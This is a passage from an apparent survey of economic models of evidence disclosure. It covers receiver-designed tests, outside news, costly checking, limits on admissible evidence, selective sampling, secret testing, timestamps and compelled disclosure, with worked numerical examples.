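With k = 1, the test gives her no information, and this case gives the disclosure threshold of Dye's model. With k = 2, we can call the outcomes fail and pass, with responses a₁ and a₂. In the earlier example, with uniform values and q = 3/4, her loss without a test is 1/27, or 0.0370.

### Choosing the test after the sender has spoken

Lichtig and Mass first consider a receiver who picks the test only after the sender has shown his proof or kept quiet. She can no longer influence him, so she wants the most informative test for the silent senders she faces. For each value, the best outcome is the one whose response is closer to it. The test is therefore deterministic, with a pass mark halfway between her two responses, a₁ and a₂. With k outcomes there are k − 1 marks, each halfway between neighbouring responses.

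A sender who knows the pass mark knows whether he will pass, so the game splits into two Dye games, one below the mark and one above it. In the example, a pass mark of c gives a₁ = c/3 and a₂ = c + (1−c)/3. The mark is halfway between them only if c = 1/3, so a₁ = 1/9 and a₂ = 5/9. Senders with proof of a value below 1/9 hide it. So do those with proof of a value between 1/3 and 5/9, who are sure to pass and will look better than they are. The receiver's loss is 1/81, a third of what it was without the test.

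### Committing to the test

For any fixed pass mark c, the receiver's loss in the example is (c³ + (1−c)³)/27. This is smallest at c = 1/2, where it equals 1/108, a quarter less than 1/81. She can't achieve this without commitment. With a mark of 1/2 the responses are 1/6 and 2/3, so once a sender is silent she would rather move the mark to 5/12, halfway between them. If senders expect that, more of those with values just above 5/12 hide their proof, and she wants to lower the mark again. The process stops only at 1/3.

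The receiver can do better still by making the outcome uncertain for some senders. Under a fixed mark of 1/2, a sender who can prove his value is 0.52 hides the proof, because he is sure to pass and get 2/3. Suppose she passes senders of that value only 70% of the time. Silence then gives him 0.7·(2/3) + 0.3·(1/6), or about 0.517, so he shows his proof. She makes a larger error when a sender worth 0.52 has no proof and fails, but the three quarters who have proof now show it. If she still responds with 2/3 to a pass and 1/6 to a fail, her average loss on senders of this value falls from 0.0215 to 0.0131.

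Lichtig and Mass prove that the best test with two outcomes always uses this device. Senders below some value x⁻ always fail and those above some value x⁺ always pass. Between the two, the chance of passing is

(x − a₁)/(a₂ − a₁)

which is exactly low enough to make a sender with proof willing to show it. The interval from x⁻ to x⁺ lies strictly between a₁ and a₂ and contains their midpoint. In the example it runs from about 0.42 to 0.57, the responses are about 0.16 and 0.69, and the loss is about 0.0083. A sender worth 0.5 passes with a chance of about 0.64, which makes silence worth 0.5 to him on average.

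Every departure from a fixed mark makes the test less accurate about senders who have no proof, so the receiver should lower the chance of passing only as far as needed to get senders with proof to show it. Senders with values below x⁻ always fail, so she cannot lower their chance any further. Those with proof of a value between a₁ and x⁻ show it, and those with proof of a value below a₁ hide it even though they are sure to fail. Between x⁺ and a₂, failing senders often enough to make them show their proof would make the test too inaccurate, and above a₂ they show it anyway.

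The proof that the chance should be exactly at the tipping point is not simple, because any change to the test changes both responses, and so the choices of all senders. Suppose that over some range the chance of passing is lower than disclosure requires. The receiver can lower it slightly for a value y in the range and raise it for a higher value z, by amounts that keep the average value of silent senders who pass the same. This lowers the average value of those who fail. Silence becomes no more attractive to anyone, and passing is now better evidence of a high value, so the original test was not the best.

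She can run such a test without knowing a sender's value by drawing the pass mark at random and keeping it secret until he has decided. In the example, the mark is 0.42 about half the time, 0.57 a little under a quarter of the time, and otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere between them. With more than two outcomes, the test works like a set of grades with uncertain boundaries between them. Lichtig and Mass compare this to bank stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve has used confidential models that banks can't fully predict.

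| What the receiver can do (uniform values, q = 3/4) | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.0370 |
| Pick a pass-fail test after the sender has spoken | 0.0123 |
| Commit to a fixed pass mark | 0.0093 |
| Commit to a random pass mark | 0.0083 |
| Commit to a random pass mark and to her responses | 0.0081 |

The last row shows that committing to responses helps the receiver once she has a test, although it gains her nothing in Dye's model without one. She responds to silence with slightly less than the average value of the silent senders, and she rewards some senders who come forward. In the example, a sender who proves 0.55 gets about 0.59. Lichtig and Mass point to proposals that regulators should let banks that admit to being at risk still pay out to shareholders. In this example, though, almost all the benefit comes from committing to the test rather than to the responses.

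Their proof relies on squared-error loss, although they expect the result to hold for some other loss functions. They also expect the receiver to use more randomness when the sender is more likely to have proof, but have not proved this.

Uncertainty can also encourage disclosure when it affects how the receiver reads the evidence. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), a firm pays to publish a report, and investors see it with some noise. The noise makes investors partly confuse the weakest firm that publishes with stronger ones, so that firm gains more from publishing. If the cost is small enough, every firm publishes, whereas without noise some would stay silent.

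### Outside news

A receiver may also learn from people she doesn't control, such as financial analysts or journalists. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, add an analyst to Dye's model. He discovers and publishes the value with probability g_I if the manager is informed and g_U if the manager is not. If neither of them discloses anything, investors' estimate t, which is also the manager's disclosure threshold, solves Jung and Kwon's equation with each side scaled by the chance that the analyst has found nothing:

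(1−q)(1−g_U)·(E[v] − t) = q(1−g_I)·∫F(x)dx, with the integral running from the lowest value up to t

More analyst coverage raises the threshold when it raises the ratio (1−g_U)/(1−g_I). This happens if analysts mostly uncover what managers already know, such as the results of a clinical trial. If an analyst then finds nothing, there was more likely nothing to find, so a silent manager looks less suspicious and more managers keep quiet, which economists call crowding out. If analysts mostly find things managers don't know, such as news about competitors, silence looks worse and managers disclose more.

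In the uniform example with q = 3/4, suppose that an analyst discovers the value two thirds of the time when the manager has it, and never otherwise. The disclosure threshold rises from 0.333 to 0.414, so managers with values between these two numbers stop disclosing. But the receiver's loss falls from 0.0370 to 0.0286.

Frenkel and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model, and the example shows why. If managers had kept to the old threshold of 1/3 and investors had known it, the loss would have been 0.02855 instead of 0.02860, so the crowding out raises the loss by only 0.00005. The managers who stop disclosing have values close to the threshold, which is also investors' estimate after silence, so investors misjudge these managers only slightly. But the analyst exposes managers with very bad news, whom investors would have overestimated by a lot.

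Some evidence supports crowding out. In *Shaping Liquidity*, Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013) studied firms after outside events changed the supply of public information about them. They found that firms use voluntary disclosure to shape what investors know, and that this makes their shares considerably easier to trade. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the published study showed that firms gave more earnings guidance after losing analysts, but that this made up for only part of the lost liquidity, which matches Frenkel and colleagues' model.

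Frenkel and colleagues add a penalty for a manager who stays silent about something an analyst then publishes. The penalty grows with investors' belief that he knew it. Managers disclose more, but some always withhold information, however severe the penalty. If almost nobody did, investors would assume that a silent manager had not known, and the penalty would be close to zero.

The result that outside news helps is less secure when the news is unreliable. Frenkel and colleagues need further assumptions if analysts see only a noisy version of the value. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), the news is either exactly right or pure noise, and it can be right only if the manager is informed. If managers disclosed every value above a fixed threshold, investors who heard news above that threshold while the manager stayed silent would know that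 the news was fake, and would think it more likely that he had no information. A manager just above the threshold would therefore do better to stay silent. In equilibrium, managers with middling values disclose at random, with a probability that rises with the value. They disclose less than they would if the news were always noise, and the paper leaves open whether investors learn more overall.

### When a cheap test leaves the receiver worse off

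In these models the outside news is free. When the receiver has to pay for the test, she can lose on balance, because the sender may leave her to find out what he could have disclosed. Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, show that applicants may disclose less when a certifier cannot commit to how much information she will gather, so she may prefer to commit to a more expensive or less accurate test. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that cheaper or more accurate testing can lower both social welfare and the quality of certification.

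For example, suppose a certifier gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 2 from approving a bad one. Half of all products are bad, 40% are good and have a maker who can prove it, and 10% are good but have a maker who cannot. A maker gains 1 from approval and loses 0.1 by putting the proof together.

If the certifier cannot test products, she rejects those that come without proof, because most of them are bad. Makers with proof show it, and she gains 0.4 per product. Now suppose she can learn a product's quality by testing it, at a cost of 0.15. Even if every maker with proof shows it, one in six of the remaining products is good, so testing each of them is worth more than it costs. But if she tests every product that comes without proof, no maker will bother to produce proof. She then tests everything and gains only 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

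If the receiver could commit to testing only nine in ten of the products that come without proof, makers with proof would again be willing to show it, and she would gain about 0.41. She might even be better off if the test cost 0.2. Testing the remaining products would then not be worthwhile if makers with proof showed it, so there is an equilibrium in which they show it and she gains 0.4.

By contrast, Lichtig and Weksler (2022) prove that, in a broad class of voluntary disclosure games, the receiver is better off in equilibrium when the sender's evidence is more informative.

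### Paying to check a claim

Sometimes the sender has no evidence, and checking his claim lowers the receiver's payoff. Suppose half the applicants for a licence are unqualified. Each applicant either claims to be qualified or withdraws and gets 0. An unqualified applicant gains 1 if the receiver accepts his claim and loses 3 if she catches him. She loses 1 whenever she checks, and a check always reveals the truth. She loses 10 if she accepts an unqualified applicant, and we can assume she also loses 10 if she turns away a qualified one.

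Suppose she commits to checking a quarter of all claims, chosen at random. A false claim then brings an average of (3/4)·1 − (1/4)·3 = 0, so unqualified applicants may as well withdraw. Only the qualified half make claims, and she checks a quarter of them, so she pays

(1/2)·(1/4)·1 = 0.125 per applicant

If she checked any less, every unqualified applicant would make a claim. With a share c of claims checked, her cost would be c + (1/2)·(1−c)·10 = 5 − 4c, which is more than 4 when c is below 1/4.

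Without commitment, this can't last. If nobody lies, checks find nothing and she stops making them. If she makes no checks, every unqualified applicant lies. If they all lie, half the claims are false, so she checks every one and nobody wants to lie. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize.

Let m be the share of unqualified applicants who lie. The share of claims that are false is then m/(1+m). She is willing to check some claims and not others only if a check costs as much as the expected damage from accepting without one:

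1 = 10·m/(1+m), so m = 1/9

Unqualified applicants are willing either to claim or not to claim only if she checks a quarter of claims, as before. Claims now come from 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9 of applicants, and each costs her 1 on average whether or not she checks it. Her expected cost is therefore 5/9 (about 0.556) per applicant, more than four times the cost with commitment.

The receiver checks the same share of claims in both cases. Commitment helps her because it removes the lies. Of the 0.556 she loses without it, accepted lies account for 0.417 and checks for about 0.139.

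A larger penalty does not replace commitment. If liars lost 9 when caught, a committed receiver would need to check only one claim in ten, at a cost of 0.05 per applicant. Without commitment, she would also check one in ten, but one ninth of unqualified applicants would still lie, because that share depends only on her own costs. More of these liars would get through, and she would still lose 0.556.

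If applicants believe the receiver's promise to check, she knows that every claim is true, so she is tempted to skip the checks. Skipping one would save her 1. If later applicants noticed and stopped believing her, she would lose about 0.431 on each of them, so three more applicants would be enough to make her keep her promise. This works only if applicants can see whether she checks.

Robert Townsend introduced the standard model of costly checking in 1979. One party to a contract privately learns his income, and the other can verify it only at a cost. If checks cannot be random, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower makes a fixed payment when his income is high enough, and the lender verifies his income when he reports that he cannot pay in full. Townsend also noted that random checks may do better. As in the licence example, it matters that the contract binds both parties.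 Borrowers report honestly because they expect checks, so the lender pays for checks that only confirm what she has been told.

### Checking as a form of uncertain evidence

Ben-Porath and colleagues found that some problems with costly checks have the same solution as a problem with Dye evidence. The dean again has one post to give to a department. Departments now have no evidence, but she can pay c to learn the value of a department's hire. She does not give the post to a department she catches lying.

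Let p(t) be the chance that a department of type t gets the post if it reports truthfully, and let t₀ be its type with the lowest value. A department of type t₀ that claims to be type t gets the post with probability p(t) less the chance of a check. To deter it, the dean must check such claims with probability at least p(t) − p(t₀). She won't check more than that, because checks cost money. Substituting this into her payoff shows that she wants to maximize the average, over the department's types, of

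p(t)·(v(t) − c), plus c·p(t₀)

summed over the departments. It is as if each hire were worth c less and the lowest type were worth an additional c/ρ, where ρ is its probability. The lowest type gets this bonus because a better chance for it weakens its reason to lie and so saves checks on everyone else. The only remaining condition is that no type may have a smaller chance than t₀. This condition would also hold if t₀ had no evidence and every other type could prove its value, because those types could always hide their proof. So the dean can find the best checking rule by solving the problem with evidence.

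Suppose English and history each have a hire worth 30 or 90, independently and with equal probability, and a check costs 10. The adjusted value is 90 − 10 = 80 for a hire worth 90 and 30 − 10 + 10/(1/2) = 40 for a hire worth 30. Because the departments are equal, the receiver can favour either one. If she favours English, it gets the post unless only history claims 90. She checks history whenever it wins, and checks English only when both claim 90. Her average payoff is 70, compared with 60 if she could not check and 75 if she knew both values.

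Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that the link covers the best rule but not the result that the dean has no need to commit to it. If history could prove with evidence that its hire is worth 90, the dean would want to give it the post. If she had to check the claim instead, and history expected her to, she would know that a claim of 90 was honest, so she would rather skip the check and save the 10. But if history expected her to skip the check, it would claim 90 every time, and she would learn nothing from the claim.

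## Should the receiver restrict what the sender may show?

A receiver who cannot run tests herself may still be able to decide which of the sender's evidence counts. An exam board can fix the questions a candidate must answer, and a court can refuse to hear some kinds of proof. Such a rule doesn't help her if she knows which evidence the sender has and he can show all of it, because she already learns everything it shows through unraveling. It may help when he can show only part of his evidence.

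Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked how much choice a sender should have over what to disclose. Their model has two possible states of the world, each signal is either favourable or unfavourable, and the sender discloses one signal. They found that, under some conditions, rules that narrow the sender's choice make disclosures more informative and so improve decisions.

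### One report out of three

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Laboratories A, B and C have each tested it, and each independently reaches the right verdict with probability 0.8. The maker has all three reports, but the buyer will read only one. She wants to buy the product only if it is good, and for her, buying a bad product is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one.

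If the maker may show any report, he shows a favourable one whenever he has one. A good product fails to get a single favourable report with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A bad product gets at least one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. If the buyer buys whenever she sees a favourable report, she is wrong with probability

(0.008 + 0.488)/2 = 0.248

When the buyer sees a favourable report, she still does best to buy, because the product is good with probability 0.67. If the maker must show her the report from laboratory A, she is wrong only 20% of the time. If she read all three reports and followed the majority, she would be wrong 10.4% of the time.

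Letting the sender choose which report to show weakens the evidence, because almost half of bad products have a favourable report from at least one laboratory. But it also means that a good product hardly ever fails because of one unlucky result. Which effect matters more depends on how likely the product was to be good before testing.

| Reports the maker may choose from | Error if 30% of products are good | Error if 50% are good | Error if 70% are good |
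|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| A or B | 0.264 | 0.200 | 0.136 |
| A, B or C | 0.300 | 0.248 | 0.152 |

When 70% of products are good, the buyer should let the maker choose between only two reports. When 30% are good, a favourable report chosen freely from three is such weak evidence that she buys nothing, and so rejects every good product. Requiring the maker to show the report from A then helps him too, because he sells 38% of the time instead of never.

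### Does the rule do more than select an equilibrium?

The buyer could get the 20% error without any rule. Suppose the maker may show any one report, but the buyer buys only if she sees a favourable one from A. A maker who has one shows it. If she sees a favourable report from B instead, she infers that A's was unfavourable. If makers with favourable reports from both B and C but not A pick one of the two at random, the product is then good with probability 0.4. She is therefore right to refuse, and neither she nor the maker has a reason to change. The choice of A is as arbitrary as the preset groups of facts in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-facts problem.

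This holds more generally, in any game with two responses and finitely many types in which every sender wants the same response. The receiver can achieve anything she could achieve with a restriction by committing to reject all the evidence it excludes. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that her best rule in such a game is credible, so some equilibrium without the restriction is at least as good for her.

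Selecting an equilibrium can still be valuable. With even odds, the maker sells 74% of the time if she accepts any favourable report and 50% of the time if she accepts only A's, so he would prefer that she accept any. She might settle which equilibrium they play by announcing which report she trusts, but a formal rule is harder to misunderstand.

A restriction does more than this in at least two situations. One is when the buyer cannot tell the signals apart. Suppose the maker ran the same test three times in his own laboratory, and nothing on a report shows which run it came from. The buyer cannot then choose to trust only the first run, because any favourable report might have come from it. With even odds, the only informative equilibrium is the one with a 24.8% error. To reduce the error to 20%, she needs a rule that lets her tell the runs apart, such as requiring the maker to register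 one of them beforehand. This rule gives her information about the source of a report as well as limiting what the maker may show.

The other situation is when commitment is valuable. The foundation director, for example, gained by refusing applicants without plans. If her office returns their applications unopened, she can't make an exception.

### When the best of several signals is better than a random one

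*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a receiver who sees n random observations with one who sees the n highest of a larger number k, and finds that either can be better off. This challenges the assumption that selection harms the person who evaluates the results. Statisticians have long treated selection as a source of error, and Blackwell and Hodges made this assumption in 1957 when they designed experiments to minimise what they called selection bias.

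Suppose an examiner wants to learn a candidate's ability, and his performance on any question is his ability plus random noise. He answers only one question, and can foresee how well he would do on each. If he chooses from k questions, he picks the one with the most favourable noise. The examiner can allow for that by lowering her estimate, but she cannot remove the spread of the noise in his best answer, which may be smaller or larger than the spread for a random question. The table gives the variance of the noise in his best answer as a multiple of the variance for a random question.

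| Distribution of the noise | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Limit as the number grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gumbel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.64 |

The difference comes from the upper tail of the noise distribution. Under normal noise, very lucky questions are rare, so the best of ten is nearly always moderately lucky, and the examiner knows roughly how much to deduct for luck. Under exponential noise, extreme luck is common enough that the best of ten might be slightly or hugely flattering. The Gumbel distribution lies exactly on the border, because choosing from more questions shifts it upwards without changing its shape.

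Di Tillio and colleagues give a test for whether selection by the sender helps the receiver. Let F(e) be the probability that the noise is below e. When the receiver sees one observation, more selection helps her if log(−log F) is concave and hurts her if it is convex. The result covers every decision in which a higher state calls for a higher action. They also prove that extreme selection reveals the state completely if and only if the noise has an unbounded hazard rate, which is the density at e divided by the probability of exceeding e. The hazard rate is unbounded for normal noise but bounded for logistic noise, so extreme selection reveals the state completely only in the normal case.

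In one sense, harmful selection is the less common case. If a coin toss decides whether the receiver sees the higher or the lower of two observations, and she doesn't know how the coin landed, she has seen a random draw. Knowing how it landed cannot make her worse off. So seeing the higher and seeing the lower cannot both be worse than seeing a random draw. When the noise is symmetric, the two are equally informative, so selecting the best cannot hurt her in every decision.

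A rule on admissible evidence should above all ensure that the receiver knows how many observations the sender chose from. With Gumbel noise, she loses nothing from the sender's selection if she knows the number, but strictly loses if she is unsure of it. A receiver who doesn't suspect selection may gain or lose from it, but as the number grows she ends up accepting everything. With normal noise, picking the best of a known number of observations makes the one shown more informative, whereas showing an observation only if it exceeds a fixed bar makes it less informative as the bar rises.

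Di Tillio and colleagues also give the receiver a reason to cap the evidence she will look at. Suppose reading each observation takes her some effort, while the sender can collect observations easily. If she lets him show as many as he likes, unraveling forces him to show them all, and she has to read them. If she commits to reading only one, he collects many to find a good one. When the hazard rate of the noise is unbounded and collecting is easy enough, she learns nearly everything from his best observation, and most of the effort is his.

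The effect of selection also depends on its type. *Persuasion bias in science* studies a simple model of a medical trial in which a biased researcher uses private information in one of three ways. When the benefit needed to justify accepting the treatment is large enough, the evaluator loses if the researcher picks subjects who respond well or reports only some outcomes, but gains if the researcher assigns subjects to the treatment according to how they would fare without it.

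A sender who cares about the truth may also pick extreme evidence. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies a sender who wants an action that differs from the receiver's ideal by a fixed amount, and who shows her one of his signals. When he has many signals, he shows one close to the highest or the lowest, although he probably has another that would reveal the state almost exactly. She corrects for the bias, but her estimate of the state is less precise. When the noise has fat tails, she may do better with a poorly informed sender who shares her preferences than with an expert whose preferences differ from hers.

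### Secret extra tests

A sender may also be able to create evidence in secret. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender publicly commits to one test, and its result is public. He can then secretly run more tests and show only the results he likes. He knows how many he can run, but the receiver doesn't. The motivating example is a drug company that must register its trials before approval but can run unregistered ones afterwards.

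In an example adapted from the paper, a hospital will buy 3 units of a drug if the chance that it works is above 2/3, 2 units if the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise none. The chance starts at 1/4, and the company wants to sell as much as possible. If the company could rule out further tests, its best public test would be one that a working drug always passes and a useless drug passes two thirds of the time. Three quarters of drugs would then pass, and a drug that passed would work with probability 1/3, just enough for the hospital to buy 2 units. The company would sell 1.5 units on average. The hospital would gain nothing from the test, because at 1/3 it is indifferent between buying 2 units and buying none.

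This arrangement may fail if the company can run tests in secret. After a pass, it could run a perfectly accurate test and publish the result only if the drug worked, which would raise sales from 2 units to 3. The hospital would then take a pass with no further result as a bad sign and stop buying.

The problem arises because the hospital doesn't know how many tests the company could run. If the hospital knew the number was five, the company could run five meaningless tests and publish them all, proving that it had hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues show that a sender whose capacity is known gets as much as he would if he could rule out further tests. In a case like the hospital's, where the capacity is unknown, he gets strictly less in every equilibrium if there are enough possible capacities and none is too unlikely.

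How this affects the receiver depends on the equilibrium. If there is no limit to the number of tests the company might be able to run, there is an equilibrium in which its public test reveals everything. The hospital assumes the worst if it sees anything less than full proof, which is the scepticism behind unraveling. The company then sells 3 units of a working drug and none of a useless one, or 0.75 on average. A ban on secret tests would double its average sales and leave the hospital with a test that is worth nothing to it. But if the hospital is nearly sure of the company's capacity, there are also equilibria in which the company sells almost 1.5 units on average.

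A ban on unreported tests removes one way of misleading the receiver, but it does not always help her. Claudia Herresthal reached a related conclusion by comparing hidden testing with testing that the receiver can observe. Hidden testing can leave both sides better off if the conflict between them is large enough. If the conflict is smaller, hidden testing can help the sender and hurt the receiver.

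### Evidence that carries a date

A rule may require the sender's evidence to include more verifiable information, such as its date, instead of limiting what he shows. Medical results and audit reports usually carry a date that others can verify. Old photographs often do not, so a news outlet can use them to illustrate a current story. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) analyzes what difference a verifiable date makes.

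In their model the state switches at random between good and bad. At some random moment the sender privately receives proof of the state at that moment, and he can show it whenever he likes. At all times he wants the receiver to assign as high a probability as possible to the state being currently good, though he discounts the future.

If the proof carries a date, the sender shows good evidence at once, because waiting would not make it look fresher and the receiver's estimate would be lower in the meantime. He shows bad evidence only once it is old enough that showing it does not lower her estimate. For example, suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad at the start and switches on average once a year in each direction, and evidence takes two years to arrive on average. He then withholds bad evidence for about 14 months. By that time, proof that the state used to be bad leaves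 her with an estimate of 0.45, the same as if he had stayed silent. Showing it also ends her suspicion that he is hiding something more recent.

Without dates, he may hold back good evidence to pass it off as fresh. Let the state switch from good to bad at rate λ₁ and from bad to good at rate λ₀, and let r be his discount rate. Suppose the receiver takes any good evidence to be new. If he waits a short time h, he loses (1−p)·h, where p is her estimate without the evidence. In return, her estimate is higher by about λ₁h once he shows it. That advantage fades at rate λ₀+λ₁ and he discounts it at rate r, so it is worth λ₁h/(λ₀+λ₁+r) in total. He therefore gains by waiting if

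p > (λ₀+r)/(λ₀+λ₁+r)

With both switching rates equal to 1 and r = 0.5, the sender waits if the receiver's initial estimate is above 0.6. Since she expects this, good evidence no longer convinces her that the state is good now.

Without dates, the sender also cannot prove that bad evidence is old. If he is impatient enough, he may withhold it for an arbitrarily long time or release it only at intervals. The receiver is therefore worse off both because she cannot tell how old the evidence is and because it reaches her later or never. Kolb and Zhou prove that dates make her better off in the main cases they compare, though for bad evidence the proof requires a sufficiently impatient sender. Before he receives any evidence, the sender has no reason to object to dates. The receiver's estimate is right on average under any strategy she correctly anticipates, so his expected payoff is the same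 with or without them.

### Showing less to a receiver with little attention

So far the receiver has restricted a sender who wants to mislead her. A sender who wants her to decide well may also have reason to show her less, because reading takes effort and she may skip the wrong things. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a sender who cares only about the quality of the receiver's decision, while she also counts the effort of learning. They prove that showing her everything is always best if and only if the decision involves a single issue, such as which of two states is true. With more issues, withholding information about one can lead her to pay attention to another.

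Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, give the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam set by someone else. The answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0), and the student loses marks according to the squared gap between her answer and the right one. Learning takes her effort equal to κ times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after. She will distinguish two neighbouring messages only if the answers they lead to differ by at least √κ times the distance between the resulting beliefs.

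Suppose the answers "true", "uncertain" and "false" are equally likely. Telling "true" from "uncertain" changes her answer by 1 and her beliefs by a distance of √2, so it is worthwhile only if κ is at most 1/2. Telling "true" from "false" changes her answer by 2 and her beliefs by the same distance, so it is worthwhile up to κ = 2. If κ is 0.6 and the teacher gives her all the answers, she tells "true" from "false" but groups each "uncertain" answer with one or the other at random. Her average loss is 2/9, or about 0.222.

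The teacher can do better by labelling about one in fifteen of the true questions, and the same share of the false ones, as uncertain. This makes "uncertain" less definite and so closer to the other two messages, and the student is then just willing to learn all three. Her average loss falls to 0.045, all of it from the mislabelled questions.

The student would not have asked for the teacher's plan, because her total loss, counting her effort, is 0.396 under it and 0.356 if she is free to learn what she likes. A receiver who makes all the effort of paying attention herself has no reason to want less information, since she can ignore what she doesn't want. The case for restriction is stronger when her mistakes harm other people, as they do when she sits on a jury. Lipnowski and colleagues cite work from 2012 by Lester, Persico and Visschers, in which a judge chooses the evidence that jurors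 may consider and the jurors then decide which of it is worth the effort of examining. In some of that work's examples, excluding evidence leads to fewer sentencing errors.

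## When does compelled disclosure leave the receiver worse informed?

If the sender already has his evidence, a duty to show it can only add to what the receiver learns. In the earlier example, the value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sender has proof of it with probability 3/4. An enforceable duty to show whatever he has cuts the receiver's expected loss from 1/27 to 1/48, because he then stays silent only when he has nothing.

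*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) describes such a duty as an infinite cost of concealment. The cost is infinite only if the receiver can always find out whether the sender holds evidence. A manager who denies having finished a forecast may be telling the truth, and a law against hiding forecasts has no effect if nobody can check. Suppose instead that a sender who hides proof faces an expected fine (the fine times the chance that he has to pay it), and that any fine comes after the receiver's decision. If nobody hid anything, a silent sender would get 1/2, so a sender with proof of a value of 0 would gain 1/2 by hiding it. The expected fine must therefore reach 1/2 before every sender with proof discloses it. At an expected fine of 1/4, senders still hide values below about 0.13.

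### When the sender chooses whether to learn

In that example, whether the sender has evidence is a matter of chance. Often he has to look for it, and a firm that has not tested its product has no results to disclose. Suppose the value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the receiver pays the sender the value she expects, and neither knows the value at first. The sender can pay 0.1 to learn the value and obtain proof of it without the receiver noticing.

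Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary, and let t be the price she pays after silence. If he doesn't learn the value, he gets t. If he learns it, he shows his proof when the value is above t and otherwise keeps quiet, which brings him (1+t²)/2 on average. Before its cost, learning therefore gains him

(1+t²)/2 − t = (1−t)²/2

The price t that she pays when he is silent cannot exceed 1/2, because a silent sender is either ignorant, with an average value of 1/2, or hiding a value below t. Learning therefore gains him at least 1/8, which is more than it costs, so he learns at any such price. She can work this out, so she knows he has proof. Unraveling then leads him to show every value, and her loss is 0.

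Now suppose she can enforce a duty to show whatever he has learned. If he spends 0.1 to learn the value, she pays him that value, which is 1/2 on average. If he doesn't, his silence proves that he is ignorant, and she pays him 1/2. Learning doesn't raise his average payment, so he stays ignorant. She estimates 1/2 for everyone, and her loss is 1/12, the same as if no evidence existed.

The sender prefers a duty to disclose. The receiver's price is right on average under either rule, so the sender expects 1/2 either way, but he spends 0.1 on learning only when disclosure is voluntary. He would like to promise not to learn, but without the duty the receiver has no reason to believe him, because she can't tell an ignorant sender from one who is hiding bad news.

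To combine the two examples, suppose three quarters of senders get proof for free, as before. If the others cannot get proof, the duty cuts the receiver's loss from 1/27 to 1/48. If the others can buy proof for 0.1, they all buy it when disclosure is voluntary, and the duty raises her loss from 0 to 1/48.

Even weak enforcement can do this damage. If the receiver expects the sender to be ignorant, she pays 1/2 for silence. With an expected fine of f, a sender who learned the value would hide it only if it were below 1/2 − f, so learning would gain him (1/2 − f)²/2. Once f is above about 0.053, this gain is less than the 0.1 that learning costs, and he can stay ignorant in equilibrium. A fine of that size has little effect on senders who already have proof. In the example with q = 3/4, it lowers the value below which they hide their proof only from 0.33 to 0.28.

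The voluntary rule becomes less reliable as the cost of learning rises. At a cost between 1/8 and 1/2, what the sender does depends on what the receiver expects. If she expects him to learn, she pays nothing when he stays silent, which makes learning worth 1/2 to him, so he learns. If she expects him not to learn, she pays 1/2 when he stays silent, which makes learning worth only 1/8, so he does not. Both outcomes are equilibria, and in a third he learns with some probability in between. Above 1/2 he never learns. Under the duty he never learns at any positive cost, so in this example the duty is harmless only when he would not have learned under the voluntary rule either.

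The example assumes that the sender's payment rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate, so revealing the value doesn't change his payment on average. Suppose instead that the receiver buys at a fixed price only if she expects a value of at least 0.6, and that a sale is worth 1 to the sender. If he doesn't learn the value, he sells nothing. If he does, he sells 40% of the time, and this expected gain of 0.4 exceeds the 0.1 cost of learning, so he learns and discloses even under the duty.

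### Products, sales and liability

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found this paradox in markets where sellers can test a product's quality more easily than buyers can. They concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. A law that required testing as well as disclosure would avoid the problem, but in the example above it would only make the seller do what he does without any law.

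Matthews and Postlewaite also asked whether buyers are better off knowing the quality when they buy. They considered information that arrives only after firms have decided how much to produce, and assumed that changes in income hardly affect demand. Buyers and firms both prefer that buyers be uninformed if income and quality are complements, meaning that money is worth more to a buyer who has a good product. Both prefer informed buyers if income and quality are substitutes. This is probably because informed buyers pay more for good products, so they have less money left when quality is high. That hurts them if they value money most when quality is high, and works like insurance if they value it least then. If income effects are large, buyers and firms can disagree, and either side may be the one that prefers informed buyers.

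The receiver's loss measures only how well informed she is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also counts the cost of learning and asks whether the information is useful to anyone or merely arrives sooner. In the uniform example, learning the value changes who pays what but creates nothing, so the 0.1 is wasted and a duty that stops the sender from spending it benefits society. If knowing the value also lets the buyer use the product better, adding g to its worth, a seller under a duty learns the value when g is more than 0.1, because the price then rises by more than he spends. Under voluntary disclosure, he learns it even if g is zero. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that imposing a duty on sellers is desirable.

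Shavell's conclusion can reverse for buyers. Suppose a prospector suspects that there is oil under a farm. If he had to tell the farmer what his survey found, the farmer would raise the price by the value of the oil, and the prospector would have paid for the survey and gained nothing. Prospectors may therefore look for oil only if they are allowed to keep silent about what they find.

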